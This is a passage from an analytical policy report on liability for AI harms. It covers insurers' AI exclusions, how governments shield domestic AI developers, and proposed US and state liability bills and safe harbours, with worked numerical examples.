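Insurers have so far mostly tried to limit their exposure. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. A standard generative AI exclusion that insurers across the country can use took effect in January 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July the organisation that drafts the standard forms said it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

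Insurers with permission to exclude AI won't necessarily do so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Many older policies also still cover AI accidents because they don't mention AI. Claims for injuries and damage to physical property remain easier to insure than most others. The main difficulty is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them.

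A few specialists do sell AI cover. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Beazley now asks customers how they manage AI before insuring them. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property or damaged someone's reputation. Chinese government guidelines issued in March 2026 promote AI insurance mainly to speed up the technology's adoption.

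The largest AI developers can buy very little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025. Adding that to the $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example would not change the developer's choice of regime. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive that doesn't pass risk on to other insurers adds no outside money and gives no outsider a reason to inspect the company.

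The effect of insurance exclusions on safety depends on which companies lose cover. A rich company that has to pay its own claims has more reason to be careful than an insured one. If a small company loses its cover and stays in business, its victims may get nothing, and it may have less reason to be careful than it would with an insurer.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI much safer even if they sell cover, because insurers have had more than two decades to improve cybersecurity and have mostly failed. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

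Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often failed to show whether a safeguard was set up properly. More thorough inspections would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. As in the earlier example, a flat premium like this leaves the developer with the $10 million regime.

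Even an insurer that inspected thoroughly would have had trouble deciding which safeguards to require. There was little evidence about which ones worked, partly because lawyers avoided written reports. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did more to limit their customers' liability than to reduce their risk, and they expect the same for most generative AI and agents. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

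Their verdict on cyber insurance may be slightly too harsh. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. But multi-factor authentication is a simple, well-understood measure, and AI developers have few such measures for their worst risks.

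Trout offers the best reply. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but his proposal differs from the market that failed. He would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one specialised mutual with no competitors, and would not let them use pure captives instead. Such an insurer could inspect its customers closely without losing them to a rival. With so few customers, it could afford experts who understood each company's models. It could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone because its rivals would benefit too.

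He doesn't expect this to help much with the largest companies' inability to pay for the worst disasters. He expects the gains to come from correcting other mistakes, such as founders' overconfidence and the pressure to launch before a rival. His argument answers the objection about competition well, but it is weaker on the missing data, since even a specialist insurer would have to price catastrophes that have never happened. The companies that own a mutual are also the ones it inspects, so they might agree to go easy on one another.

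Both sides want better information about AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff would require companies to report incidents now rather than wait for insurers to collect the data, and CSIS wants a national incident database for insurers to use. In Texas, insurers could look up a driller's record before setting its premium. Reports of serious incidents under California's SB 53 could start to provide a similar record for AI developers, if insurers are allowed to see them.

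## How states shield their own AI companies

A government can weaken a developer's reason to be careful even when the developer has plenty of money. Protection of this kind is easiest to define by its effect: it is anything a state does that lowers the damages its companies expect to pay, whether or not officials meant to help them. It takes four main forms:

- Statutory shields. A law caps damages or bars certain claims, as the United States does for nuclear accidents.
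- Lenient courts. Judges demand little care from developers, or favour local companies.
- Immunity. Courts refuse to hear a claim because the defendant belongs to a state.
- Weak enforcement. The victim wins but can't collect the money.

Suppose a developer's agent will cause $100 million of harm in a year, half the victims will sue, and half of those will win. The developer expects to pay $25 million in damages, so it would gain by buying a $10 million safeguard that prevented the harm. Its expected damages would fall to $5 million if a statute limited awards to a fifth of the loss, if judges found fault in one case in ten instead of one in two, or if four out of five winners never collected. Any one of these changes would make the safeguard cost more than it saved the developer, but someone who looked only at statutes would notice just the first.

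### Room for error in Chinese courts

In March 2026 Zhang Jun, the president of China's Supreme People's Court, said in his annual report to the national legislature that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation" (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). His example was a case about a mistake made by a generative AI service. The developer won because it had taken due care and the claimant had suffered no actual harm. Zhang didn't name the case, but it closely resembles the Hangzhou one about the university campus.

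An American developer could win a negligence case for the same two reasons. Unusually, the head of the judiciary presented the result as a contribution to an industry's growth, and the court gave a similar reason for choosing the fault standard. A lower-court judge who is unsure whether a developer was careful enough can infer that the top court would rather see the developer wrongly cleared than wrongly held liable. This probably makes fault harder to prove, but nobody has measured by how much.

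The leniency mainly concerns developers' honest mistakes. According to Dang, the same report promised "resolute legal regulation" of people who exploit AI to violate others' rights. Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes a similar emphasis in the court's September guidance, which holds people liable for cloning a face or voice without consent, and businesses liable for algorithms that harm consumers by charging them different prices without good reason. These rules put more pressure on those who misuse AI than on the developers whose testing could prevent accidents.

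### Home advantage

Chinese courts have also favoured local companies, though the evidence comes from ordinary commercial disputes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, explain that local governments used to control their courts' budgets and judges' promotions, and officials wanted local taxpayers to win. In a survey by the Supreme People's Court just before a 2014 reform, 68% of local judges named local protectionism as the major reason for biased rulings.

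The reform moved control over money and appointments to provincial governments. It reached different places in different years, so Liu and colleagues could compare courts that had already changed with courts that had not. They collected 133 million judgments from 2014 to 2021 and found more than 6 million civil suits between companies. The losing side in China normally pays the court fees, which gave them a measure of who had won:

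defendant's win rate = plaintiff's share of the fees ÷ total fees

If a court orders an outside plaintiff to pay 30,000 yuan of a 40,000 yuan fee, the local defendant's win rate is 75%.

After the reform, local defendants' win rate against outsiders fell by 7.3%, and by 15.8% for companies with connections to the local government. Part of the drop could have come from a change in the mix of companies and cases, so Liu and colleagues also compared cases filed before the reform and decided just before it with those filed before the reform but decided just after. The same judges ruled for the local side less often after the reform. Small outside companies also became more willing to sue large local ones, which suggests that the bias had kept some claims out of court.

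The reform did much less about companies with connections to provincial or central government, which kept most of their advantage. Plaintiffs from other provinces still faced some bias. A leading AI developer is more likely to have such connections than an ordinary local manufacturer. Liu and colleagues repeat reports that Huawei has never lost in its home court, and that Tencent wins 88% of its cases and ByteDance 98%. All three develop AI models. But the figures come from an online forum, and a large company may win because it hires good lawyers and settles its weak cases.

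The study can't show how judges would treat a person injured by an AI system. That person might also avoid the developer's home court, because Chinese procedure generally lets a victim sue where the harm occurred. Repeating the test for AI cases would be hard because, according to Liu and colleagues, in 2024 an internal database for court staff replaced the public one they had used.

### The Chinese drywall cases

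The best-documented example of Americans suing a Chinese company in American courts concerns drywall, the plasterboard used for interior walls. After hurricanes and a housing boom caused a shortage, American builders imported large amounts of it from China between 2004 and 2006. Some of it gave off foul-smelling gas that corroded wiring and ruined appliances. Most of the defective board came from Knauf, a German company with a Chinese subsidiary, and Taishan, a Chinese company whose ultimate parent belonged to the state.

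The same federal judge in Louisiana handled the claims against both. Knauf began defending itself in July 2009 and agreed to settle in December 2011, at an estimated cost of $1.1 billion. Owners could have their homes completely repaired. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2020) recounts how differently Taishan behaved:

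- 2010. Taishan had ignored two lawsuits, although the claimants had properly served it with the papers. The court ordered it by default to pay $2.6 million for seven homes. Taishan appeared on the last day for an appeal and argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it.
- 2011 and 2012. Thirteen lawyers flew to Hong Kong to question Taishan's witnesses, but arguments over translation made the sessions useless. The judge went to Hong Kong himself to supervise a second round.
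- 2014. Two panels of appeal judges confirmed that the court had jurisdiction. Taishan still didn't pay, and it failed to attend a hearing about its assets. The judge fined it $40,000 for contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part.
- 2015. Taishan returned to court and paid the judgment and the fine.
- 2019. Taishan agreed to pay $248 million to settle most of the remaining claims.

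The settlement came to about $63,000 for each of the 3,948 known claimants, and their lawyers asked for a third of it for fees and expenses. In an early trial against Knauf, the judge had put the cost of repairing one family's house at $137,000. The claimants also gave up any personal injury claims and received nothing for them. Some of the gap reflects weaker claims, since Taishan disputed that it had made all of the drywall. But the judge also approved the deal because Taishan had few or no assets in the United States, which has no treaty with China on enforcing judgments.

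Delay itself was valuable to companies. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, a $100 million payment delayed by ten years costs it about $46 million in today's money.

State ownership added another obstacle. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, American courts generally can't hear claims against a foreign state or a company it owns, with some exceptions. In *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana dismissed the claims against CNBM Group, the state-owned company at the top of Taishan's corporate family. The exception for commercial activity did not apply because the group had only invested in companies that invested in the drywall business. The exception for torts did not apply either, because it requires the wrongful conduct itself to take place in the United States. The claimants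 also failed to show that the group ran Taishan from day to day.

The plaintiffs alleged that CNBM Group had coordinated its subsidiaries' response to the litigation, including Taishan's decision to skip the 2014 hearing. The judge held that this would be irrelevant even if true, because the claims concerned the drywall and not the conduct of the lawsuit.

Sovereign immunity would protect few Chinese AI developers. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that a company qualifies as an instrument of a foreign state through ownership only if the state directly owns most of its shares. A privately owned developer would not qualify, and the drywall maker Taishan itself did not. For most AI claims, delay and collecting damages would be harder problems than immunity.

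### Preemption in the United States

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so Congress could shield AI developers very broadly through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A December 2025 executive order aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, as quoted by WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation. But a president can't abolish state tort claims by executive order, so the proposals in Congress matter more.

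None of the main proposals would clearly remove ordinary tort claims. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI reads even that proposal as exempting generally applicable laws, so negligence law, which applies to everybody, would probably have survived.

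The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026, is narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would preserve general laws, rules about the use of AI, and common-law remedies, meaning claims developed by judges, such as negligence. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, confirms that product liability claims would remain.

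Past Supreme Court decisions suggest that this protection for victims is only partial. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. Federal law displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the court held that this phrase, which the House draft also uses, did not cover common-law claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), however, the court rejected a claim over a car without an airbag, even though the statute preserved common-law liability. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and a jury verdict would have removed that choice.

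Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a federal agency deliberately let developers choose between asking users to approve an agent's payments and running automated fraud checks. A developer that chose the checks could argue that a jury cannot hold it liable for leaving out the approval step.

The draft would restrict state legislatures more than judges. If a state made developers strictly liable for catastrophes, a developer could object that the law regulated model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects development and use to be hard to separate where a law affects how companies train or test their models. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling".

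Preemption can also come with new duties for developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a draft that would displace some state AI rules but make developers and deployers liable for failing to prevent foreseeable harm. In September 2026 three leading senators were negotiating a similar bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. The bill's effect on developers' expected damages would depend on whether victims could sue over the new duty and whether they would keep their existing claims. The negotiators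 had published no text that answered either question.

### Working for the government

American law already shields some companies that supply the state. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his family blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

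- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched them.
- The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the military sometimes has to trade safety against performance, and that juries should not punish a contractor for the military's choice.

Suppose the army commissions an AI agent to direct supply trucks and specifies that it must reroute them without human approval. If a truck hits somebody because no person checked the route, the developer has a good defence. The defence is much weaker if the army buys the same general-purpose model as everyone else, because officials did not specify how that model should behave.

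The duty to warn covers only dangers that the contractor knows about. A developer that never tested how its agent behaves near pedestrians has nothing to disclose, so the defence adds to the incentive not to test.

Ordinary government reviews do not provide this protection, because an agency that examines a finished model has not ordered its design. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which some developers share new models with federal agencies before release so the agencies can assess security risks. A developer could cite such a review as evidence of care, but a review for cyberattack risks is not evidence that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

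### Europe and competitiveness

European governments worried about the effect of liability on industry long before AI. In negotiations over the first product liability directive, Britain and others pressed for the development risk defence because they feared that manufacturers would otherwise stop innovating. The same concern lay behind the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in 2025. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had argued in an influential 2024 report that regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies.

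Withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive was a poorly targeted way to help European AI developers. The directive would have made claims easier to prove against any company whose AI harmed someone in Europe. American companies make many of the leading models that Europeans use, so they benefit from the withdrawal at least as much as European developers do. The clearest European beneficiaries are businesses that use AI, such as employers with automated recruitment systems.

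### Do strict rules hand the market to foreigners?

The law that governs a product liability claim depends mostly on where the victim lives or was injured, not on where the company is based. EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the victim lives, provided that the product was on sale there. Most American courts give great weight to the place of injury. This weakens a common argument for protection, which is that if one country makes its developers pay for more harm, developers elsewhere will undercut them.

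If German law adds €10 per user to a developer's expected damages, it does so for French, American and Chinese developers alike. The rule may raise prices or keep some products out of Germany, but it gives foreign sellers no advantage there. A French developer that sells in Brazil would generally face Brazilian law, as its competitors do. Strict rules at home could still hurt a company that causes accidents there while developing its models.

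The argument is stronger if foreign companies can avoid paying. A Chinese developer that expected to pay only three in ten German judgments would face a cost of €3 per user, and could undercut its rivals by €7. Courts sometimes enforce foreign judgments without a treaty. In 2009 a California court enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million against Robinson Helicopter, an American manufacturer, over a crash in China, and in 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment. But victims can't count on this, as the drywall judge recognised.

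A foreign company that wants to keep its customers has more to lose by ignoring a judgment. A US court can seize what American subscribers owe a Chinese AI service, or it can bar the service from doing business in the United States, as the judge barred Taishan. In Europe, the victim can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative.

Open-weight models create a larger gap because users can get them without buying from anyone. An American business can download a Chinese model's files for free and run them on its own computers. The developer then has no American revenue to seize, and a court might not have jurisdiction over it. 600 Camp's *Stream of commerce, from China to Virginia* (2014) explains that the courts had jurisdiction over Taishan in one case because it had sold directly to a Virginia customer, adapted its product for that customer and planned to expand its sales.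 Judge Elrod's appeal ruling (2014) upheld the default judgment on that basis. A developer that posts the same files for the whole world has done none of these things. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey by an English manufacturer's machine could not sue the company there because it had not targeted the state.

American companies increasingly use foreign AI models. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. That would make it easier to start a lawsuit against them, but having an agent doesn't mean a provider has assets in the country that could pay a judgment.

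The victim can still sue the American business that deployed the model, and the liability rule affects which model that business prefers. Suppose flaws in either an American or a Chinese model would cause $1 million of harm a year. The American developer expects to pay half of this and adds $500,000 to its price. If the deployer is liable only for its own carelessness, it can avoid that charge by switching to the Chinese model, and the victims lose the $500,000. If the deployer is liable for all harm from the model's flaws, it gains nothing by switching, because it must then pay the half that the American developer would have paid. A stricter rule for deployers can therefore protect domestic developers from this kind of competition. The EU's rule is closer to the stricter one, since a business that sells an AI product under its own name is strictly liable for injuries from a defect in the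 model inside it.

### When protection might be justified

One argument for protection is that developers don't capture all the benefits of their models, as Ramakrishnan points out. But a liability shield is a crude remedy, because it helps careless companies most. In the example at the start, a cap at a fifth of the loss saves the developer $20 million. A more careful competitor that expected to pay $2.5 million would save only $2 million, so the cap removes most of the financial advantage of being careful.

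Uncertain law is another reason to shield AI companies. One jury might blame a chatbot for discussing suicide with a distressed user, and another for refusing and ending the conversation. A developer that can't tell what the law requires may spend money on the wrong precautions or withdraw the product. The House draft would do little to reduce this uncertainty, because it would leave juries free to disagree. Clearer standards would help more, and some proposals protect only companies that meet them.

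The security argument is most convincing for specific tasks. A government may need a company to build a risky defensive system, and the company may refuse if one accident could bankrupt it. The government may also fear depending on a foreign supplier if domestic ones leave the market. These concerns support protection from liability for work that the government orders, but not for consumer products such as an agent that books holidays.

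A state can protect a company and still compensate victims. In 1976, insurers refused to cover manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine that the US government wanted to give to the whole population. Congress let injured people claim against the government instead, and let the government recover the money from any negligent manufacturer. The manufacturers agreed to supply the vaccine and still had a reason to make it carefully.

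Temporary protection can also last much longer than planned. The House draft's preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. In 1957, Congress first limited nuclear liability for ten years, but the current limit runs until 2065.

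## Proposed liability rules for AI

Some current proposals would make AI developers easier to sue. Others would create safe harbours, which protect developers from certain claims if they meet stated conditions. Congress had passed none of the American bills by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

| Proposal | Status | What the victim must prove | Who can sue | Who pays or gains protection |
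|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, introduced 2025 | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | Individuals and attorneys general | The developer pays; the deployer pays if the developer can't |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill, announced September 2026 | Recklessness or unreasonable conduct (reports differ) | Victims of AI hacking | Developers and users pay |
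| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, October 2026 | Harm by an agent, but not carelessness | Third parties | The developer pays |
| Senate duty of care | No published text; talks stalled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Developers would escape some state AI laws |
| Ball's certification plan | Policy paper, 2025 | No claim over customers' misuse | No one, for that misuse | Certified developers gain protection |
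| RISE Act | Senate bill, introduced 2025 | Recklessness or wilful misconduct by the developer | Clients of professionals who use AI | Developers that publish certain information gain protection |
| EU strict rule for high-risk AI | Calls from Parliament; no bill | Harm and causation | Anyone harmed | The operator pays, up to a cap in one version |

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. Judges would no longer have to decide, as Judge Conway did, whether a chatbot is a product. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin says it will force companies to develop products "with safety in mind".

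A claimant could win by proving any of the following:

- Careless design. The claimant would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the developer's design was manifestly unreasonable.
- Careless instructions or warnings. The claimant would have to show that the developer knew about the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers need not warn of obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to users under 18.
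- A broken warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product.
- A defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer took all possible care.

Liability for a dangerous defect is strict, but it is unclear how often victims could rely on it. The bill defines design to include unexpected skills and behaviour, so an agent's tendency to break into accounts counts as a design problem. If courts required proof of a safer alternative in every such case, victims would lose whenever no known precaution would have worked, which is Weil's worry. If courts let victims rely on the dangerous defect alone, developers would have to pay for those harms too.

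The bill would make a defect easier to prove. A jury could infer one from the kind of accident that defects usually cause, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for obvious malfunctions. A product that broke a safety law would also count as defective, though obeying the law would not guarantee protection from liability.

The bill's largest change for AI agents is its definition of harm, which includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. Someone whose savings an agent sent to a fraudster could claim for the loss, which is difficult under ordinary negligence law. The bill lets individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue. Its headings mention harm to businesses, but it gives businesses no clear right to sue, so a wholesaler whose records an agent deleted might still have to rely on state law. The bill would also be hard to apply to models that a developer is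 only testing, because its test for defects applies at the time of sale or distribution.

The bill would let claimants recover their legal fees as well as their losses. Suppose an AI agent causes someone to lose $5,000 and a lawsuit would cost her $15,000. Without fee recovery, she would lose money by suing even if she won. Under the bill, she would gain money on average if her chance of winning was above 75%. More such lawsuits would strengthen the developer's incentive to invest in safety, although the bill doesn't provide for punitive damages to make up for victims who never sue.

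Under this bill, a business that deploys an AI system would have the same liability as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the federal claim against the business if the developer was in the case and could pay. The bill would therefore put little pressure on a retailer that carelessly gave its AI agent too much access, though a victim might still sue the retailer for negligence under state law.

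If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would pay whatever the developer would have owed. This would matter most for foreign open-weight models, because businesses could no longer avoid the cost of claims by choosing one. Businesses would also have a reason to check that a start-up was insured before buying its agent.

The same rule could put some companies in DuPont's position. The definition of a deployer includes anyone who operates an AI system for use by others, so it might cover a cloud company that runs a start-up's medical model. If the start-up went bankrupt, patients could sue the cloud company, which might then refuse medical customers, as DuPont did. An exemption for companies that only supply computing power would reduce this risk.

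Developers could not use contracts to escape these rules. Courts would refuse to enforce terms that waived a victim's or deployer's rights, ruled out a particular court or procedure, or unreasonably limited liability. A developer that capped its liability to a business customer at a year's fees would have to persuade a court that the cap was reasonable.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), as introduced, would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a product there. The Attorney General could ask a court to block developers that failed to do so, and the bill would require a public register of agents.

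The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the lawsuit was filed afterward. This could help families win compensation, but it can't change decisions developers have already made.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Studies of American product liability found little sign that stricter rules made widely sold products safer, which weakens the case for the bill where the victims are customers. The case is stronger where the victims are strangers, who cannot influence the developer through what they buy. Viscusi and Moore found that research rose with moderate liability but fell when liability was very high. This is a reason to worry about the bill's scope, since its definition of AI is broad enough to include much ordinary software.

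### Congress in autumn 2026

The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. It also quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Bessent's approach therefore depends on closing gaps in the law, which the administration prefers to leave to the courts.

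Senate negotiators were considering a new duty to design advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the government could also have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and that companies could have challenged this in federal court. Negotiators mainly disagreed about who would test the models. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts.

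*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider disagreement over how far the bill should go, including concerns from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Everett and Gold report that by late September the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

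Evidence from car safety supports a power to block model releases better than evidence from workplace safety does. John Graham found that carmakers responded mainly to regulators and to concern for their own reputations, while workplace inspections seem to have achieved little. But the workplace regulator had millions of sites to inspect, whereas this bill would cover only the few companies with the most advanced models. An agency could examine each company much more closely, if it had the expertise.

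On September 30, several senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senator Hawley had announced a bill the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. On October 1, Roll Call described the bill as forthcoming, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

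Stanciuc describes the test differently, as whether the developer put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills. The wording matters because a developer that never tested for those skills has probably acted unreasonably, but victims may struggle to show that it was reckless, which usually means ignoring a known danger. In cybersecurity interviews, Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers discouraged written reports after attacks, which suggests that a recklessness test would lead some companies to keep fewer records.

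At the September hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. He recommended strict liability for developers. A week later, Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the House draft on preemption, proposed a similar rule in her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which is a discussion draft, according to her news release (Targeted News Service). The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

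The workplace evidence supports the CLAIM Act more than the other proposals, since workers' compensation also imposes liability regardless of fault and seems to have reduced workplace deaths considerably. But employers carry insurance and see injuries often, while a small AI developer might face one claim that it could never pay. Texas drillers became more careful when the state made them insure against such claims, so strict liability for AI would probably work better with a similar insurance requirement. Large claims could also lead developers to withdraw products, as they led some manufacturers to stop selling vaccines.

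Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released her draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The November elections improved the prospects for such plans. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability for the new Congress in January. None of these plans has been introduced as a bill yet, and President Trump could veto any that pass.

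A bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have already introduced would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Even without a new right to sue, an audit that identified a danger could help a victim show that the developer should have fixed it.

### Certification in exchange for protection

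In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes rewarding developers for meeting a high standard, instead of making them easier to sue. The government would authorise private bodies to check developers' safety practices, and developers could choose whether to take part. Those that passed would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, but not from claims under consumer protection or civil rights law.

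Ball prefers private bodies because he doubts that a central regulator could keep up with how quickly AI changes. The private bodies would examine the whole company, including models it used only internally, so the plan would cover some risks that American product liability misses. They could also help competitors share safety research without breaking antitrust law.

Suppose misuse of a model causes $100 million of expected harm, but victims recover only 20% of it. Safeguards costing $15 million would reduce the harm to $40 million. Under ordinary liability, the developer wouldn't buy them, because they would save it only $12 million in damages. If a safe harbour gave the developer full protection from liability in exchange for certified use of the safeguards, it would pay $15 million instead of $20 million in expected damages. The total cost of harm and safeguards would fall from $100 million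 to $55 million. A safe harbour can therefore improve safety when victims recover little through lawsuits, although victims of the remaining harm would get nothing from the developer.

One objection is that certifiers would compete on leniency. If one required only $1 million of paperwork, the developer would save another $14 million by choosing it, and the harm would stay at $100 million. Ball replies that the government would supervise certifiers and could revoke a careless one's licence. This would also end the protection of the developers it had certified, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. In this example, however, a developer that expected to owe $20 million after losing its protection would choose the strict certifier only if it thought the lax one had more than a 70% chance of losing its licence. Officials might also hesitate to punish a certifier if this would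 expose several major companies to lawsuits at once.

Experience elsewhere supports the objection. Cyber insurers avoided thorough inspections partly because customers could go to a competitor. Esther Duflo and colleagues found a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Ball wants certifiers to compete so that better methods can emerge, but a government could keep several certifiers without letting each developer choose its own.

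Ball has also suggested letting contracts replace tort law for most AI harms. In Hyperdimensional, he imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that divide the risk between a developer and a business customer and include terms for compensating bystanders. A reader objected that the central problem is what a careless developer owes a stranger it has no contract with. Lawmakers could require every contract to cover strangers, as Ball's plan allows, but they would then have to decide how much protection strangers deserve, which tort law already determines.

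California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's certification scheme. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified developers, and certification would have helped them defend themselves against claims for injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

### Protection in exchange for publication

Some safe harbours require developers to publish information but not to have their safety practices certified. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in 2025, would give some developers immunity from civil claims if they published information about how their models work and where they fail. The bill's findings, summarised in Congress Docket's *S. 2081*, concern AI errors in professional services such as medicine, law and finance. Professionals would remain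 responsible for how they used the models. According to NBC News, the bill would not protect developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, and would not cover self-driving vehicles.

Two findings from other industries support the RISE Act's division of liability. Doctors who feared lawsuits seem to have bought safer equipment, and pilots and aircraft owners took more care after Congress protected the manufacturers of old planes. But both groups could reduce the danger themselves. A doctor who can't tell when a model is wrong can only avoid using it, or check every answer and lose much of the benefit. The Act also assumes that clients can win claims against professionals, which may be difficult if relying on a widely used model counts as reasonable care.

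An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield AI developers from liability when their models cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in spring 2026.

California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so many would gain protection in Illinois for work they had to do anyway. A published plan also does little good if the company doesn't follow it. Akey and Appel found that plants polluted more once their parent companies had better protection from liability. This is a reason to expect less care from developers protected by the Illinois bill, particularly those rich enough to have paid large claims. The bill would make less difference to a small developer that a disaster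 would bankrupt anyway.

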